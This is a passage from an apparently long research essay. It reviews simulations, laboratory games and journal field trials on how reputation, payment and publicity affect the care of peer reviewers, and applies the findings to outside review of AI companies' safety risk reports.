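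The editor could also accept or reject some papers without review. Authors with scores below the median risked immediate rejection, and those above it had a chance of immediate acceptance, with probabilities that depended on their distance from the median. Careless writing and reviewing still dominated, apart from one exception discussed below.

A bonus for the whole journal had the largest effect. Everyone who published in a period, even those whose papers were bad, received an extra payment of twice the share of good papers among all those the journal had published so far. This bonus resembles the prestige of appearing in a respected journal. Scientists who wrote carefully and reviewed carelessly took over. The journal published only good papers, and peer review contributed only random rejections. Adding the immediate decisions based on reputation did not change this outcome.

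Even with the bonus, authors still have a reason to write bad papers, since these take less effort than good ones. Righi and Takács attribute the result to the editor's use of author reputations and to the many careful scientists present at the start. The arithmetic above suggests how starting with many careful scientists helps. With a full bonus, publication is worth 5 instead of 3, so writing good papers is worthwhile as long as a fifth of reviewers are careful, and careless authors may disappear before careful reviewers do. Under the model's rules, a strategy that no one follows cannot return. Occasional random switches of strategy, like those in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, might make this good outcome less stable.

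### Care reserved for the well known

Careful reviewing survived in one form, among reviewers who knew the author's name and took more care when the author had a high public score. This strategy gained a notable share of the population when both reviewers had to approve a paper and the editor also accepted or rejected some papers immediately based on reputation. However, the reviewers who followed it wrote careless papers themselves.

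A high score from the editor was valuable because it could get a paper accepted immediately. Writing good papers was a risky way to earn one, since random reviewers rejected most of them. Reviewing accurately was easier, but it mainly helped with papers that were likely to be published, because the editor could confirm that an approval was correct only after publication. Papers by well-known authors were the most likely to be published. Reviewers who used this strategy judged papers by unknown authors at random, like everyone else.

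Outside reviewers of risk reports always know whose work they are reading. If they behaved like the simulated reviewers, they would check the reports of the best-known companies and skim those of obscure developers. Thorough reviews of famous companies' reports would then not show that other reports had been reviewed carefully. Yet a little-known developer with weak safeguards may need a careful reviewer more than a famous company does.

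The parallel with safety reports is incomplete. In the simulation, a famous author's paper is published and everyone learns whether it was good. A famous company's report gets more readers, who may notice a mistake in the review but do not learn whether the risk was low. Its reviewers would therefore have a reason to avoid mistakes that readers can spot, but less reason to check what readers cannot see.

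### Which assumptions fit safety evaluations

Careful reviewers in the simulation are never wrong, but real ones often miss things. Thurner and Hanel (2010), in *Peer-review in a world with rational scientists*, cite an experiment in which journal reviewers received a paper with eight deliberate errors and found two on average. If careful reviewers judge correctly only three times out of four, writing good papers is worthwhile only when more than two-thirds of reviewers are careful, compared with one-third when careful reviewers are always right. Reviewers of risk reports may do even worse, because they depend on the company for much of the evidence.

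Most simulations of peer review also assume that each submission has a true level of quality. Feliciani, Luo and colleagues (2019), in *A scoping review of simulation models of peer review*, found this assumption in 35 of 44 models. Without it, two reviewers can disagree widely and both be right. If Cotra is correct that the field has no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI, some disagreements about risk reports are of this kind and don't help distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones.

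The assumption that everyone learns a paper's quality after publication fits safety evaluations worst. If a claim that a risk is low is false, the error may never be discovered. Some claims do get tested. For example, months of public use gave METR evidence about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. But such tests mostly show what a model can do and reveal little about rare disasters.

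This also changes which verdict is safest for the reviewer. A journal reviewer can safely reject a paper because nobody learns what a rejected paper was worth. With risk reports, it is safer to agree that the risk is low, because each year without a disaster seems to confirm it. A reviewer who warned of a 5% chance of disaster will probably look wrong, even if the warning was accurate.

Other assumptions make the simulation too pessimistic. Its scientists care only about payoffs, but Righi and Takács call peer review a "miracle" because real reviewers often review carefully at the expense of their own research. They point to surveys in which reviewers stress social motives. Some reviewers of risk reports probably have similar motives. The simulation indicates what reputation and self-interest would achieve without them.

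The simulation also has a single journal. Righi and Takács expect competition between journals to improve reviewing, since a journal with poor reviewers would lose its standing. Competition between AI companies might not help in the same way if the public cannot tell strict reviewers from lenient ones.

Finally, the weight of 0.1 on reviews is a modelling choice. Small changes to it made no material difference, but a weight near 1 would describe a different system. Outside reviewers of AI companies may work in such a system, because their reviews are public and carry their names, whereas the simulated scientists' public score ignores reviewing. Citation data and similar records could show how much credit people give for reviewing.

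Public credit for reviews can also fail to reward careful reviewing. *Double blind vs. open review* (Radzvilas, De Pretis and colleagues, 2020) simulated 1,800 authors and 1,800 reviewers, with each reviewer choosing how much effort a paper must show to be accepted. When reviews were public, reviewers earned a reputation bonus for accepting papers of above-average effort. Small bonuses could raise authors' effort, but large ones sometimes lowered it. Radzvilas and colleagues suggest that reviewers became complacent when most papers were good, and authors could then benefit from submitting poor ones. A reviewer with the lowest standards earned the same bonus for a good paper as the strictest one, so the bonus rewarded association with good work. Reviewers of a respected company could gain credit in the same way.

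Using a revised version of the model, Radzvilas, De Pretis and colleagues found in *Incentives for Research Effort* (2022) that public reviews could raise authors' effort in a range of circumstances, though the effect depended on several other influences. The two versions differ in emphasis, which is a reason not to rely heavily on any one simulation. Feliciani and colleagues found that researchers had rarely tested such models against data and had never tested existing models against one another. A public catalogue of simulations lists no code for Righi and Takács's model, which makes it harder for others to check how much its results depend on its details.

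### How much harm careless reviewers do

Righi and Takács explain why reviewers might become careless. Thurner and Hanel took the number of bad reviewers as given and measured the damage. Their 1,000 simulated scientists differ in ability, and each paper goes to two reviewers, each of whom is one of three types. Correct reviewers accept papers at least as good as the average of those recently accepted. Random reviewers accept or reject by coin toss. "Rational" reviewers reject anything better than their own usual work, to avoid being outshone, and accept weaker papers if they are above a fixed minimum.

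The average submission had a quality of 100. When all reviewers were correct, the average accepted paper scored above 120, about two standard deviations above that average. Replacing 10% of the reviewers with rational ones lowered the score of accepted papers by almost one standard deviation, and replacing 10% with random ones lowered it by about as much. When each type made up a third of the reviewers, the journal's selection was hardly better than chance.

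This fragility arises partly because correct reviewers compare each submission with recently accepted papers, so every poor paper accepted lowers the standard for the next. Standards for risk reports could fall in the same way if reviewers judged each report by the previous ones. If correct reviewers kept a fixed standard, the damage would presumably be limited to the papers that careless reviewers handle.

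Thurner and Hanel also simulated telling reviewers to be stricter. Accepted papers got worse because only the correct reviewers obeyed. These reviewers accepted fewer papers, which gave the rational reviewers more influence over which papers were accepted. An appeal for higher standards in outside review could likewise mostly affect reviewers who are already careful.

Feliciani and colleagues identify Thurner and Hanel's simulation as one of the two that later researchers built on most. The other line of work includes a simulation of 200 scientists in which reviewing uses up resources and reviewers' own experiences as authors affect how they review. When the journal published a quarter of submissions, the error rate was 28% if scientists were careless at random and 43% if they reviewed carefully only when the journal had accepted their own last paper. The rate was about 20% if they reviewed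 carefully only when the last reviewer had judged their paper accurately, whether or not the journal had accepted it.

Reciprocity thus improved reviewing when scientists responded to fair treatment and made it worse when they responded to favourable treatment. When the journal published three-quarters of submissions, the three error rates were all between 12% and 15%, so the difference mattered mainly under strong competition. An AI company that rewards reviewers for accuracy, even when their verdict is unfavourable, would resemble the scientists who responded to fair treatment. But those scientists knew the true quality of their own papers, and a company may not know how dangerous its model is.

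### When careful reviewing can sustain itself

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer model in which authors either aim for acceptance or do riskier exploratory research, and reviewers either check claims or rely on superficial signs of merit. Checking takes time, but reviewers have a private reason to do it because they place some value on being right. Acceptance-oriented papers add to the workload, which makes superficial reviewing more attractive. As superficial reviewing spreads, writing such papers becomes more attractive too.

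Two outcomes can then be stable. In one, reviewers check and authors explore. In the other, reviews are superficial and authors do acceptance-oriented work. In Liu and colleagues' illustrative example, authors start to prefer acceptance-oriented work when more than a quarter of reviews are superficial, and reviewers start to prefer superficial reviewing when more than half of authors are acceptance-oriented. Both outcomes produce the same number of published papers, but their scientific value is 40% lower in the second, so the decline would not show up in a count of publications.

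This qualifies the pessimism of Righi and Takács. If reviewers care enough about being right and the workload is manageable, careful reviewing can last without an outside reward. If it has already collapsed, small improvements may not restore it. In the example, a large enough reward for careful reviews always restores care eventually, and a temporary one can work if it lasts until enough authors and reviewers have changed their habits. The same is true of assigned, separately funded checks if they cover more than 75% of submissions. The percentages come from invented inputs, and only the possibility that early habits persist carries over to AI safety.

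### Rewarding the visible half of a job

In Righi and Takács's model, writing a careful paper does not make it harder for a scientist to review carefully. In practice, the two tasks compete for the same hours. *The peer review game* (Bianchi, Grimaldo and colleagues, 2018) simulates scientists who must divide limited resources between publishing and reviewing. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) had already studied such conflicts more generally in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, where they asked how an employer should pay someone who has several tasks when only some are measurable.

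Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. The bonus could make teaching worse even if teachers worked harder. An outside reviewer's headline findings are like test scores, and the checking behind them is like the rest of the teaching.

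A small version of the model shows why. Let v be the hours a reviewer spends on visible work and k the hours spent on checking that nobody sees. The reviewer receives a fixed amount w plus a reward a for each visible hour, and the personal cost C of working depends only on the total number of hours:

reviewer's payoff = w + a × v − C(v + k)

Moving an hour from checking to visible work leaves the total hours, and so the cost, unchanged but adds *a* to the reward. If *a* is even slightly above zero, the reviewer should stop checking altogether. If *a* is zero, the reviewer has no reason to prefer either task and is willing to divide the hours as the funder asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work for a fixed wage because they enjoy it up to a point. If the review is worthless without checking, a fixed wage is the best contract, even though the funder could measure visible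 work and pay for it.

Tasks usually compete less completely than this. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best reward for the general case, and without the part that concerns financial risk it is:

best reward = (value of an hour of visible work) − (value of an hour of checking) × (hours of checking that each visible hour displaces)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an hour of visible work is worth 10 and an hour of checking is worth 30. If each visible hour displaces 0.2 hours of checking, the best reward is 10 − 6 = 4. If it displaces half an hour, the best reward is 10 − 15 = −5, so the funder should pay nothing extra for visible work and would gain by discouraging it. The reward should be weaker when the hidden task is more valuable or when visible work displaces it more easily.

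The argument fails if the tasks support each other. Checking the data may make it easier to write an interesting review, in which case rewarding the review also encourages checking. Displacement in the formula then becomes negative, and the best reward rises above 10. Such mutual support is plausible for checks that uncover a serious error, since errors attract attention, but less plausible for checks that confirm what the company reported, which take just as long and give the reviewer little to write about.

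It also fails if somebody can measure the checking, for instance by redoing a sample of it, because the funder can then reward both tasks. A fixed wage works only for people who will do some checking without extra pay. A reviewer with no interest in the work would take the money and do neither task, so even a distorted incentive might be better than none.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest separating the tasks where possible. One person would do the work that is easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another would do the rest for a fixed wage. A review organisation could employ some people only to check data, and not judge them by publications or press coverage. The organisation itself would still compete for attention, so its managers would have to protect those jobs when money is short.

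Reputation is harder to weaken as a reward than a bonus, which an employer can abolish, because nobody controls how much attention journalists, donors and other researchers give to a striking finding. Even if a funder offers a reviewer a steady grant that does not depend on publicity, the reviewer will still know that a headline improves the chances of getting the next grant.

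## Laboratory games with visible and hidden reputations

Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people put their effort where it earns a reward. Laboratory games can test whether this holds when the reward is a good reputation, because researchers can have the same person make the same costly choice in public and in private. The players are mostly students, who play for small sums of money and usually know one another only by pseudonyms.

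### Contributing while reputation counts

Semmann (2003), in *Human Cooperative Behavior*, describes an experiment that he published with Milinski and Krambeck in 2002. It combined two games, which 114 first-year students played in 19 groups of six. In the public goods game, each player could pay 2.50 Deutschmarks (DM) into a pool, which the researchers doubled and divided equally among all six. If everyone paid, each player made a profit of DM 2.50. But players got back only about DM 0.83 of their own payment, so each did better by not paying.

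In the helping game, a donor could give up DM 2.50 so that another player received DM 4. Before deciding, the donor saw everything the recipient had done in both games. Players could never repay their own donor, so any reward for a good record had to come from third parties.

Ten groups alternated between the two games for 16 rounds, and their contributions to the pool stayed close to the high starting level. Players who had just refused to contribute were less likely to receive help in the next round. Players who withheld help from them kept their own money, which is the advantage of shunning in Panchanathan and Boyd's theory.

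The other nine groups played eight rounds of the public goods game before they began helping one another. Their contributions fell, even though the researchers had told them they would play both games and those who most often refused to contribute did later receive less help. A reward several rounds away apparently motivated these players less than one in the next round, and reviewers may have to wait months for theirs.

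All 19 groups ended with four rounds of the public goods game. The researchers told ten of them that no more helping rounds would follow. Contributions fell in those groups and held up in the nine that still thought their reputation might matter. According to the abstract, contributions drop "quickly to zero" when players expect no more helping rounds, but the group averages in the chart never go below 35%, so some players kept contributing.

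The announcement also told players that the game was nearing its end, which alone could have lowered contributions. Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski (2004), in *Strategic investment in reputation*, avoided this problem by giving each player two names. Donors in the helping game could see what a player had contributed under one name but never under the other. According to Semmann's thesis, 120 students took part, half using the visible name first in the main test and half the hidden one. Contributions averaged 63% and 66% under the visible name, and 44% and 48% under the hidden one. Hiding the players' choices reduced contributions by a little under a third.

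### Helping with and without an audience

Engelmann and Fischbacher found a larger effect in *Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game* (2009). Their experiment is the closest laboratory counterpart to the visible and hidden parts of a review. They divided 80 students in Zurich into five sessions of 16, each with 80 rounds. In every round, the computer paired the players at random and chose one of each pair as the donor. A donor who helped lost 6 points, and the recipient gained 15.

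A player's score was the number of times they had helped in their last five decisions as donor. Half the players had a public score for the first 40 rounds and a private one for the last 40, and the other half had the reverse. Donors saw a recipient's score only if it was public. Players with private scores could still reward others for a good record, but could not gain a reputation themselves.

Donors whose own score was public helped 74% of recipients with public scores and 69% of those with private scores. When a donor's own score was private, nobody could reward them for helping, but donors still helped 37% and 32% of these recipients, about half as often.

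The students varied widely around these averages. Twenty of the 80 never helped while their score was private but did so several times while it was public. Another 23 helped at least twice as often when their score was public. About a fifth helped no more often when it was public. If reviewers vary as much, the choice of reviewer may matter as much as the reward.

Given how other players responded, a public score of 4 out of 5 earned an average of 2.42 points per round, compared with 1.92 for a perfect 5. The most common public score was 4, and the most common private score was 0. A reviewer with similar incentives would do only enough checking to look reliable.

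Students who helped much more when their own score was public, and paid little attention to other people's records, earned the most, at 1.23 times their session's average. Students who took others' records into account but changed their own behaviour little or not at all when their score was public earned 0.69 times the average. Leimar and Hammerstein had predicted that players who cared only about their own score could take over a population. In outside review, organisations that were careful only where others could see it could similarly attract more funding than conscientious ones and outgrow them.

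The private helping rate may overstate how much people help when they feel completely unobserved. Engelmann and Fischbacher acknowledge that some students may have wanted to look good to the experimenters, who could see every decision. But the students knew for certain whether other players would see what they did, while a reviewer rarely knows which calculation a critic will repeat. Even a small risk of exposure might keep some reviewers careful, and the experiment had no intermediate condition to show how large that risk must be.

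### Paying the people who rate others

Players in these games could see exactly who had helped, but a scientist's reputation often depends on a reviewer's opinion of the work. In *Does incentive provision increase the quality of peer review?*, Squazzoni, Bravo and Takács (2013) added a reviewer to an investment game and concluded that material rewards tend to make reviewing worse. Bravo, Squazzoni and Takács describe the game in detail in a fuller version of the paper.

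An investor, who represents a journal editor, starts with 10 units of money and can send any part of it to an author. The researchers triple whatever the investor sends, and the author, who also starts with 10 units, decides how much to return. If the investor sends everything, the author has 40 units. Returning 20 leaves both with 20, while returning nothing leaves the author with all 40.

A third player, the rater, represents the reviewer. The rater sees how much the author received and returned when they last played that role, and rates this behaviour as negative, neutral or positive. The investor sees the rating before deciding how much to send. An author who returns little may get a bad rating and receive less from the next investor.

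In the experiment, 136 students played 30 rounds with changing partners. One group had no raters, and the other four differed in how raters earned money.

| Raters' pay | Average investment | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| No raters in the game | 3.22 | 2.00 |
| Nothing | 5.07 | 6.87 |
| A fixed 10 units | 3.61 | 3.75 |
| The same as the investor earned | 5.21 | 6.42 |
| The same as the author earned | 4.50 | 4.75 |

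With unpaid raters, authors returned more than three times as much as they did without raters. Giving raters a fixed payment removed most of this gain because paid raters were more lenient, so authors could keep more and still look trustworthy. On average, unpaid raters gave a positive rating only to authors who returned about a third of the money they held, whereas raters on fixed pay accepted a quarter or less.

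Raters who earned the same as authors were also lenient, presumably because they shared the authors' interests. Raters who earned the same as investors were about as strict as unpaid ones, but cooperation in their group fell from 0.64 in the first half of the game to 0.56 in the second, on an index from 0 to 1. In the group with unpaid raters, it rose from 0.60 to 0.67.

Bravo and colleagues suggest that payment weakened the raters' sense of duty by turning a moral task into a matter of self-interest. The fixed payment may instead have been a poor incentive, since raters received it however bad their ratings were. The evidence for either explanation is limited because each pay scheme was tested on only one group of 27 students, who met one another repeatedly. The statistical tests treat these students as independent, but one group may have happened to develop more trusting habits than another.

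The experiment also measured raters' strictness but not their effort. They saw on the computer exactly what the author had returned, so they had nothing to investigate. Paying people might make them more lenient but also lead them to spend longer checking data. Journals have tested paying real referees, who have to read the manuscript.

Nobody rated the raters, so the unpaid ones cannot have been strict out of concern for their own reputation. They may have cared about fairness, or wanted authors to behave well because the raters would themselves be investors in other rounds. Bravo and colleagues recommend giving reviewers public credit, for example by printing their names in published articles and considering their reviews when choosing editorial boards. Their experiment showed that authors responded to ratings, but it did not test whether public credit would improve the ratings.

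### Rating someone who will rate you

When raters have reputations, those reputations may depend on the people they rate. Li, Louis and colleagues tested whether this leads to inflated ratings in *Reciprocity in Peer Assessments* (2024). They asked participants in Britain and the United States to roll a die in private and report the result online. The reported number set another participant's bonus in pounds, except that a six paid nothing. Nobody could check an individual report, but honest reports would produce an average bonus of £2.50, so a higher average meant that some people had lied to benefit the other participant.

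Li and colleagues collected 940 usable reports. In the one-sided condition, people who rated a stranger and were rated by somebody else reported £2.66 on average, which was 6% too high. Pairs who rated each other simultaneously reported £2.88. When one member of a pair went first and the other saw that rating before replying, the first rater reported £3.05, which was 22% too high.

The evidence that mutual rating caused this difference is weak. The 39p gap between these two groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054), and the gap between simultaneous mutual rating and one-sided rating could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.29). In another condition, one person rated a second, who then rated a third. The first raters in these chains also averaged £3.05, although the people they rated could not rate them in return.

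There was better evidence of reciprocity among those who replied. They gave slightly higher ratings to people who had rated them generously, but the correlation was only 0.14. In the chains, where they rated a third person, the correlation was close to zero. Li and colleagues consider it an open question whether people inflated their ratings strategically.

Participants in this study met once, anonymously, and typically finished within five minutes. Lasting relationships could have a stronger effect. AI companies don't usually publish ratings of their reviewers, but they can reward generous reviewers by inviting them back, and some evaluators have social ties to the companies.

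### Is reputation a universal currency?

Milinski (2016), in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, argues that any costly act that benefits others improves a person's reputation, which they can then use like money wherever they need help. The public goods experiments support this, since players who earned a good reputation in one game benefited from it in another.

A good reputation can also be valuable outside the group in which someone earned it. Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski (2005), in *Reputation is valuable within and outside one's own social group*, found that players rewarded people who had contributed to another group's pool as readily as those who had contributed to the players' own. Milinski writes that players did so even though they recognised which partners came from their own group. However, according to Semmann's thesis, 103 of the 228 students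 said they had not been aware of whether a partner came from their own public goods group, so some of the equal treatment may have been due to inattention.

Even gifts to charity can improve a person's standing. In another experiment in the thesis, 12 groups of seven students could give money to one another and to UNICEF. One student in each group had secret instructions to give to UNICEF either every time or never. Other players refused to help the regular donors 30% of the time, compared with 52% for those who never gave. But each Deutschmark donated brought back only DM 0.33 in extra help. Donations to UNICEF also won votes in a mock student election, whereas generosity to other players had no clear effect on votes. The two kinds of generosity earned different rewards at different rates, so reputation is less like a single currency than Milinski suggests.

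If Milinski is broadly right, people with no interest in a particular report, such as universities and funders in other fields, could reward its reviewers. This would increase b, the later benefit of a good review. Experts already respected for other work would also have more to lose if someone discovered that they had put their name to a careless review.

But reviewers who can earn a good name anywhere can also look for the easiest way to do so. If a week spent checking one company's data improves a researcher's standing only as much as an afternoon spent writing a popular commentary, a researcher who wants only a good reputation will write the commentary. Those who still publish reviews will have a reason to finish them quickly and move on to something else.

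The second argument seems stronger where thoroughness is hard to see. In the UNICEF experiment, everyone knew that a gift to the charity cost the same as a gift to another player. Readers of a review usually don't know how much work it took, so they can't give more credit to a review that took a week than to one that took an afternoon. The prospect of being rewarded elsewhere may therefore encourage more people to publish reviews without making the reviews more careful.

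Reputation also seems to be harder to earn by refusing or punishing than by giving. Milinski describes a test of whether people follow image scoring or the standing rule, which excuses justified refusals. Each of 23 groups included a student secretly instructed never to help anyone. Other players later penalised those who had refused to help this student almost as often as image scoring predicts. Giving players extra information to judge whether a refusal was justified made no obvious difference. Milinski also reports that people in other experiments gained reputation by rewarding others but not by punishing them, even when the punishment was deserved.

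This is discouraging for a reviewer who withholds an endorsement from a poor risk report. But unlike the students, a reviewer can publish reasons for refusing. Readers who understand those reasons may be fairer than players who saw only a list of yeses and noes.

### From pressing a button to reviewing a risk report

The experiments by Semmann and colleagues and by Engelmann and Fischbacher are good evidence that visibility changes effort. The researchers controlled when players' choices were visible, and the same people behaved differently when their choices were hidden, so differences in character between people who seek attention and people who avoid it cannot explain the effect. It is much less certain that the effect would be as large in outside review of AI safety evaluations.

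A player helps by pressing a button, and a session of Engelmann and Fischbacher's experiment took little more than an hour. METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report took two months. Over that time, reviewers repeatedly decide whether to ask for another document or accept an explanation. Professional pride or curiosity may keep them working when nobody is watching, but fatigue and other deadlines could lead them to do less. The games measured none of these influences, so the finding that people helped half as often in private does not show how much unseen checking reviewers would skip.

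Reputation probably rewards thoroughness less well than the games suggest, because their players could recognise good behaviour without any expertise. A donor either helped or did not, and the computer displayed the choice correctly. Experts can read an entire review of a risk report and still disagree about whether the review is good.

The researchers also took care to keep players anonymous. In Semmann's experiments, students picked their own connecting cable from a tangle of identical ones and collected their winnings alone in a booth, so nobody could tell which student was using which pseudonym. By contrast, the few people who review frontier AI companies know one another and the staff whose work they assess. They can spot a colleague's carelessness from details an outsider would miss, but they may lose a friend, a future employer or access to the next model if they criticise it.

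## Field trials in journals and AI conferences

Journals and AI conferences have tried to influence reviewers with deadlines, money, publicity and threats to reject the reviewers' own papers. These measures can change how many people review, how quickly they finish or how carefully they work, but improving one does not necessarily improve the others. Care is harder to measure than the number or speed of reviews, and most trials judge it by an editor's opinion of the finished report.

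### A public record of speed

*What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?* (2014) reports the trial closest to a test of reputation. Chetty, Saez and Sándor randomly assigned about 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics* to four groups. The control group had six weeks to submit a report. A second group had four weeks, and a third had four weeks and received $100 for meeting the deadline. The fourth had six weeks, but knew that the journal would publicly post how long each referee took.

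The median referee in the control group took 48 days to review a paper. The four-week deadline reduced this to 36 days, even though there was no penalty for missing it, and the $100 payment reduced it by another eight. Publicly posting review times saved only two or three days compared with the control group. It had the largest effect on tenured professors, who responded less than other referees to the deadline and the money but apparently dislike being seen as slow.

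The public record showed how quickly referees worked but not how carefully, so a referee could improve it by reading the paper less closely. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts that some would. Referees who expected cash or public posting wrote slightly shorter reports, but editors followed their recommendations as often as other referees'. That is weak evidence of the reports' quality, since an editor can follow bad advice. The results don't suggest that publicity made anyone more careful, and none of the interventions had much effect on how many people agreed to review.

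A public record of how fast organisations review risk reports might have similar effects. It would have counted against METR, which took two months to review Anthropic's first risk report.

### Paying referees

Cotton, Alam and colleagues found in *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion* (2025) that a larger payment had a modest effect at a medical journal, *Critical Care Medicine*. For about six months, the journal alternated between two weeks of offering reviewers $250 and two weeks of offering nothing. Of the invitations that offered the payment, 49.8% led to a completed review, compared with 42.2% of the others. Paid reviews arrived after about 11 days instead of 12.

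Payment seems to have worked partly by getting more of the reviewers who accepted an invitation to deliver a report (94% of paid reviewers, compared with 88% of unpaid ones). The difference in how many people accepted an invitation was small enough to be due to chance.

Payment made no visible difference to the quality of reports. Cotton and colleagues' conference abstract, *Monetary Incentives for Peer Review at a Medical Journal*, reports that the editors' median score was 75 out of 100 for both groups, but the editors scored only 205 of the 333 reports.

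Much of the money went to people who would have reviewed anyway. The 206 paid reviews cost about $51,500. If the people offered payment had completed reviews at the same rate as those who weren't, they would have produced about 175, so each additional review cost more than $1,600. Cotton and colleagues estimate that paying every reviewer would cost the journal nearly $150,000 a year.

In a pilot in the second half of 2024, *Biology Open* both paid reviewers and signed contracts with them in advance. Two of the journal's ten academic editors used these reviewers. Some reviewers were on a retainer, and freelancers earned £220 per paper. *Fast & Fair peer review* reports that every paper in the pilot received a first decision within seven business days.

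The contract also covered quality. Reviewers had four working days, and the editor then gave each review 0, 50 or 100 points. Reviewers who scored 50 got advice on how to improve, and those who scored 0 got no payment and no further invitations. Every review scored 100, according to *A step towards feasible payments for reviewers?* (2025), published by EASE, an association of science editors, so the scores can't be used to tell careful reviewers from acceptable ones. The reviews may all have been good, but editors may also have been unwilling to deny a colleague £220 over a merely adequate report.

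In April 2025 the journal extended the scheme to all direct submissions for which it had suitable paid reviewers. Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days* gives the results for that year.

| | Conventional review | Paid review |
|---|---|---|
| Average working days to first decision | 37.7 | 5.5 |
| Invitations accepted | 23% | 67% |
| Invitations without a reply | 39% | 13% |
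| Accepted invitations that led to a review | 87% | 98% |
| Papers finally accepted | 61% | 59% |

Editors also gave fewer low scores to paid reviews than to conventional ones. Acceptance rates were similar, so there was no sign of the leniency that fixed payments produced among raters in the laboratory investment game. But the journal did not assign papers to the scheme at random. It sent papers on subjects outside the paid reviewers' expertise through conventional review, and good reviewers may be hardest to find for those subjects. The paid reviewers had also applied for the work and promised to answer invitations within a day. The results therefore favour the combination of selection, contract, deadline and payment, but do not show how much the payment contributed.

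### Published and signed reviews

Publishing a review shows its content as well as its speed. *What is open peer review?* describes the hope that this will motivate reviewers by making their work more visible and letting them get credit for it as scholarly activity.

*The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior* (Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues, 2019) covers 18,525 reviews from 2010 to 2017 at five Elsevier journals that tried publishing their referees' reports. During the pilot, which most of the journals joined in November 2014, the journals published the reviews of every paper they accepted. Referees who agreed to review could not opt out of publication, but they could choose whether to reveal their names.

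Bravo and colleagues found that publication had no significant effect on referees' willingness to review, their recommendations or the time they took, once the analysis allowed for a general decline in willingness over time. The share of invited referees who agreed to review fell from 43.6% before the pilot to 30.9% during it, but the same decline occurred at five comparable journals outside the pilot.

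The tone of the reports hardly changed either. Men wrote slightly more positive reports during the pilot, but the evidence for this was weak given the size of the sample. Bravo and colleagues used the length of reports only to adjust their analysis of tone, so they did not establish whether publishing reports made them longer. They also did not measure whether referees checked papers more carefully.

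Only 8.1% of referees agreed to sign. Those who did made noticeably more favourable recommendations, probably because referees chose whether to sign after finishing the review. They could sign a favourable review to gain the author's goodwill, or stay anonymous after a critical one to avoid retaliation. A reader who judged referees by their signed reviews would therefore overestimate how favourable their reviews are overall.

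The journals also did not publish reviews of rejected papers. A referee who found a fatal error would get no public credit for it, much as a reviewer of a risk report gets none for an error that the company quietly corrects before release.

About three in five of the scientists who answered the *Survey on open peer review* expected publication to improve reviews, but the survey report describes the evidence as inconclusive and cites a 2010 randomised trial by van Rooyen and colleagues that found no improvement. In that trial, the *BMJ*, a medical journal, told some reviewers that it might post their signed reviews online. Many of the people it approached declined to take part. The reviewers who were told this spent longer on their reviews than the others did, but their reviews were rated no better. This is the most direct evidence from a journal on whether a public audience improves reviewing.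 It suggests that an audience can make reviewers spend more time without making their reviews more useful, although the raters may have missed an improvement.

### Can readers recognise a good review?

That possibility matters because reputation depends on whether readers can recognise a good review. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) investigated this at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference. The researchers recruited 7,740 authors, reviewers and meta-reviewers (who oversee the reviewing of several papers). These evaluators scored 9,870 reviews from 1 to 7, and most of those reviews received more than one score.

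Excluding ties, two people who had scored the same two reviews disagreed about which was better roughly 30% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random scoring. This suggests that evaluators shared some sense of what makes a review good, but did not apply it reliably.

Goldberg and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model, which treats each score as a sum of three parts:

score = quality of the review + leniency of the evaluator + random variation

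They estimated the variance of each part of the score, or how widely it differs from case to case. With the variance of quality set to 1, the variance of leniency was about 0.44 among evaluators who had not handled the paper, and random variation added about 1.47. Quality thus accounts for 1/(1 + 0.44 + 1.47), or 34%, of the variance in one person's scores. Averaging five such people's scores would raise this to about 72%. A funder judging a review's quality would do much better to ask five experts than one.

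Averaging does not remove mistakes that most evaluators share, though, because in the model, quality is whatever they agree on. Goldberg and colleagues found one such mistake in a randomised trial. They padded ten reviews without adding useful content, for instance by repeating the summary or copying in the paper's abstract, which raised the average length from 268 words to 755. They then showed each of 458 people, who had not seen the reviews before, either the original or the padded version of one review.

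The original reviews scored 3.73 on average and the padded versions 4.29. When a score for a padded version was paired at random with a score for its original, the padded version's score was higher 64% of the time, counting ties as half. Padded reviews gained most on coverage (whether a review dealt with everything it should), but they also scored higher on how well the reviewer had supported the criticisms. Experienced meta-reviewers also preferred the padded versions, though by a smaller margin.

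Authors had a stronger bias towards praise. Goldberg and colleagues found 418 cases in which an author had scored two reviews of the same paper, one recommending acceptance and the other rejection. The two reviews were similar in length, and other evaluators thought them about equally good. Yet authors scored the favourable review 1.4 points higher on average, even though they gained nothing from it. An AI company that rates the reviewers of its risk report is in the same position, but it has more to gain from a favourable verdict.

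*The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (2025) suggests releasing reviews in stages, so that authors rate them before knowing the verdict and cannot use their ratings to retaliate. An AI company could likewise rate reviewers' questions before it sees their conclusions, although it might guess the conclusions if the questions are searching.

There is some evidence that expert readers can tell when a review has substance. Goldberg and colleagues cite an older study in which researchers sent reviewers an invented medical manuscript with deliberate flaws and asked editors to rate the reviews. Reviews that found more flaws tended to get better ratings. The NeurIPS evaluators had also volunteered for a study in which their scores had no consequences. They might have read more closely if the scores had decided who received an award, but reviewers would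 then have had more reason to pad their reviews.

The NeurIPS evaluators could read the paper under review, but readers of an outside review usually cannot see the internal evidence that the reviewers examined, so they have to rely more on how the review looks. AI safety work may also be harder to judge. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored research proposals rather than reviews, and their preferences initially matched only 53% of the time, little better than chance. Agreement reached 68% for judgements that researchers had discussed with a colleague and felt strongly confident about.

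### Putting the reviewer's own paper at risk

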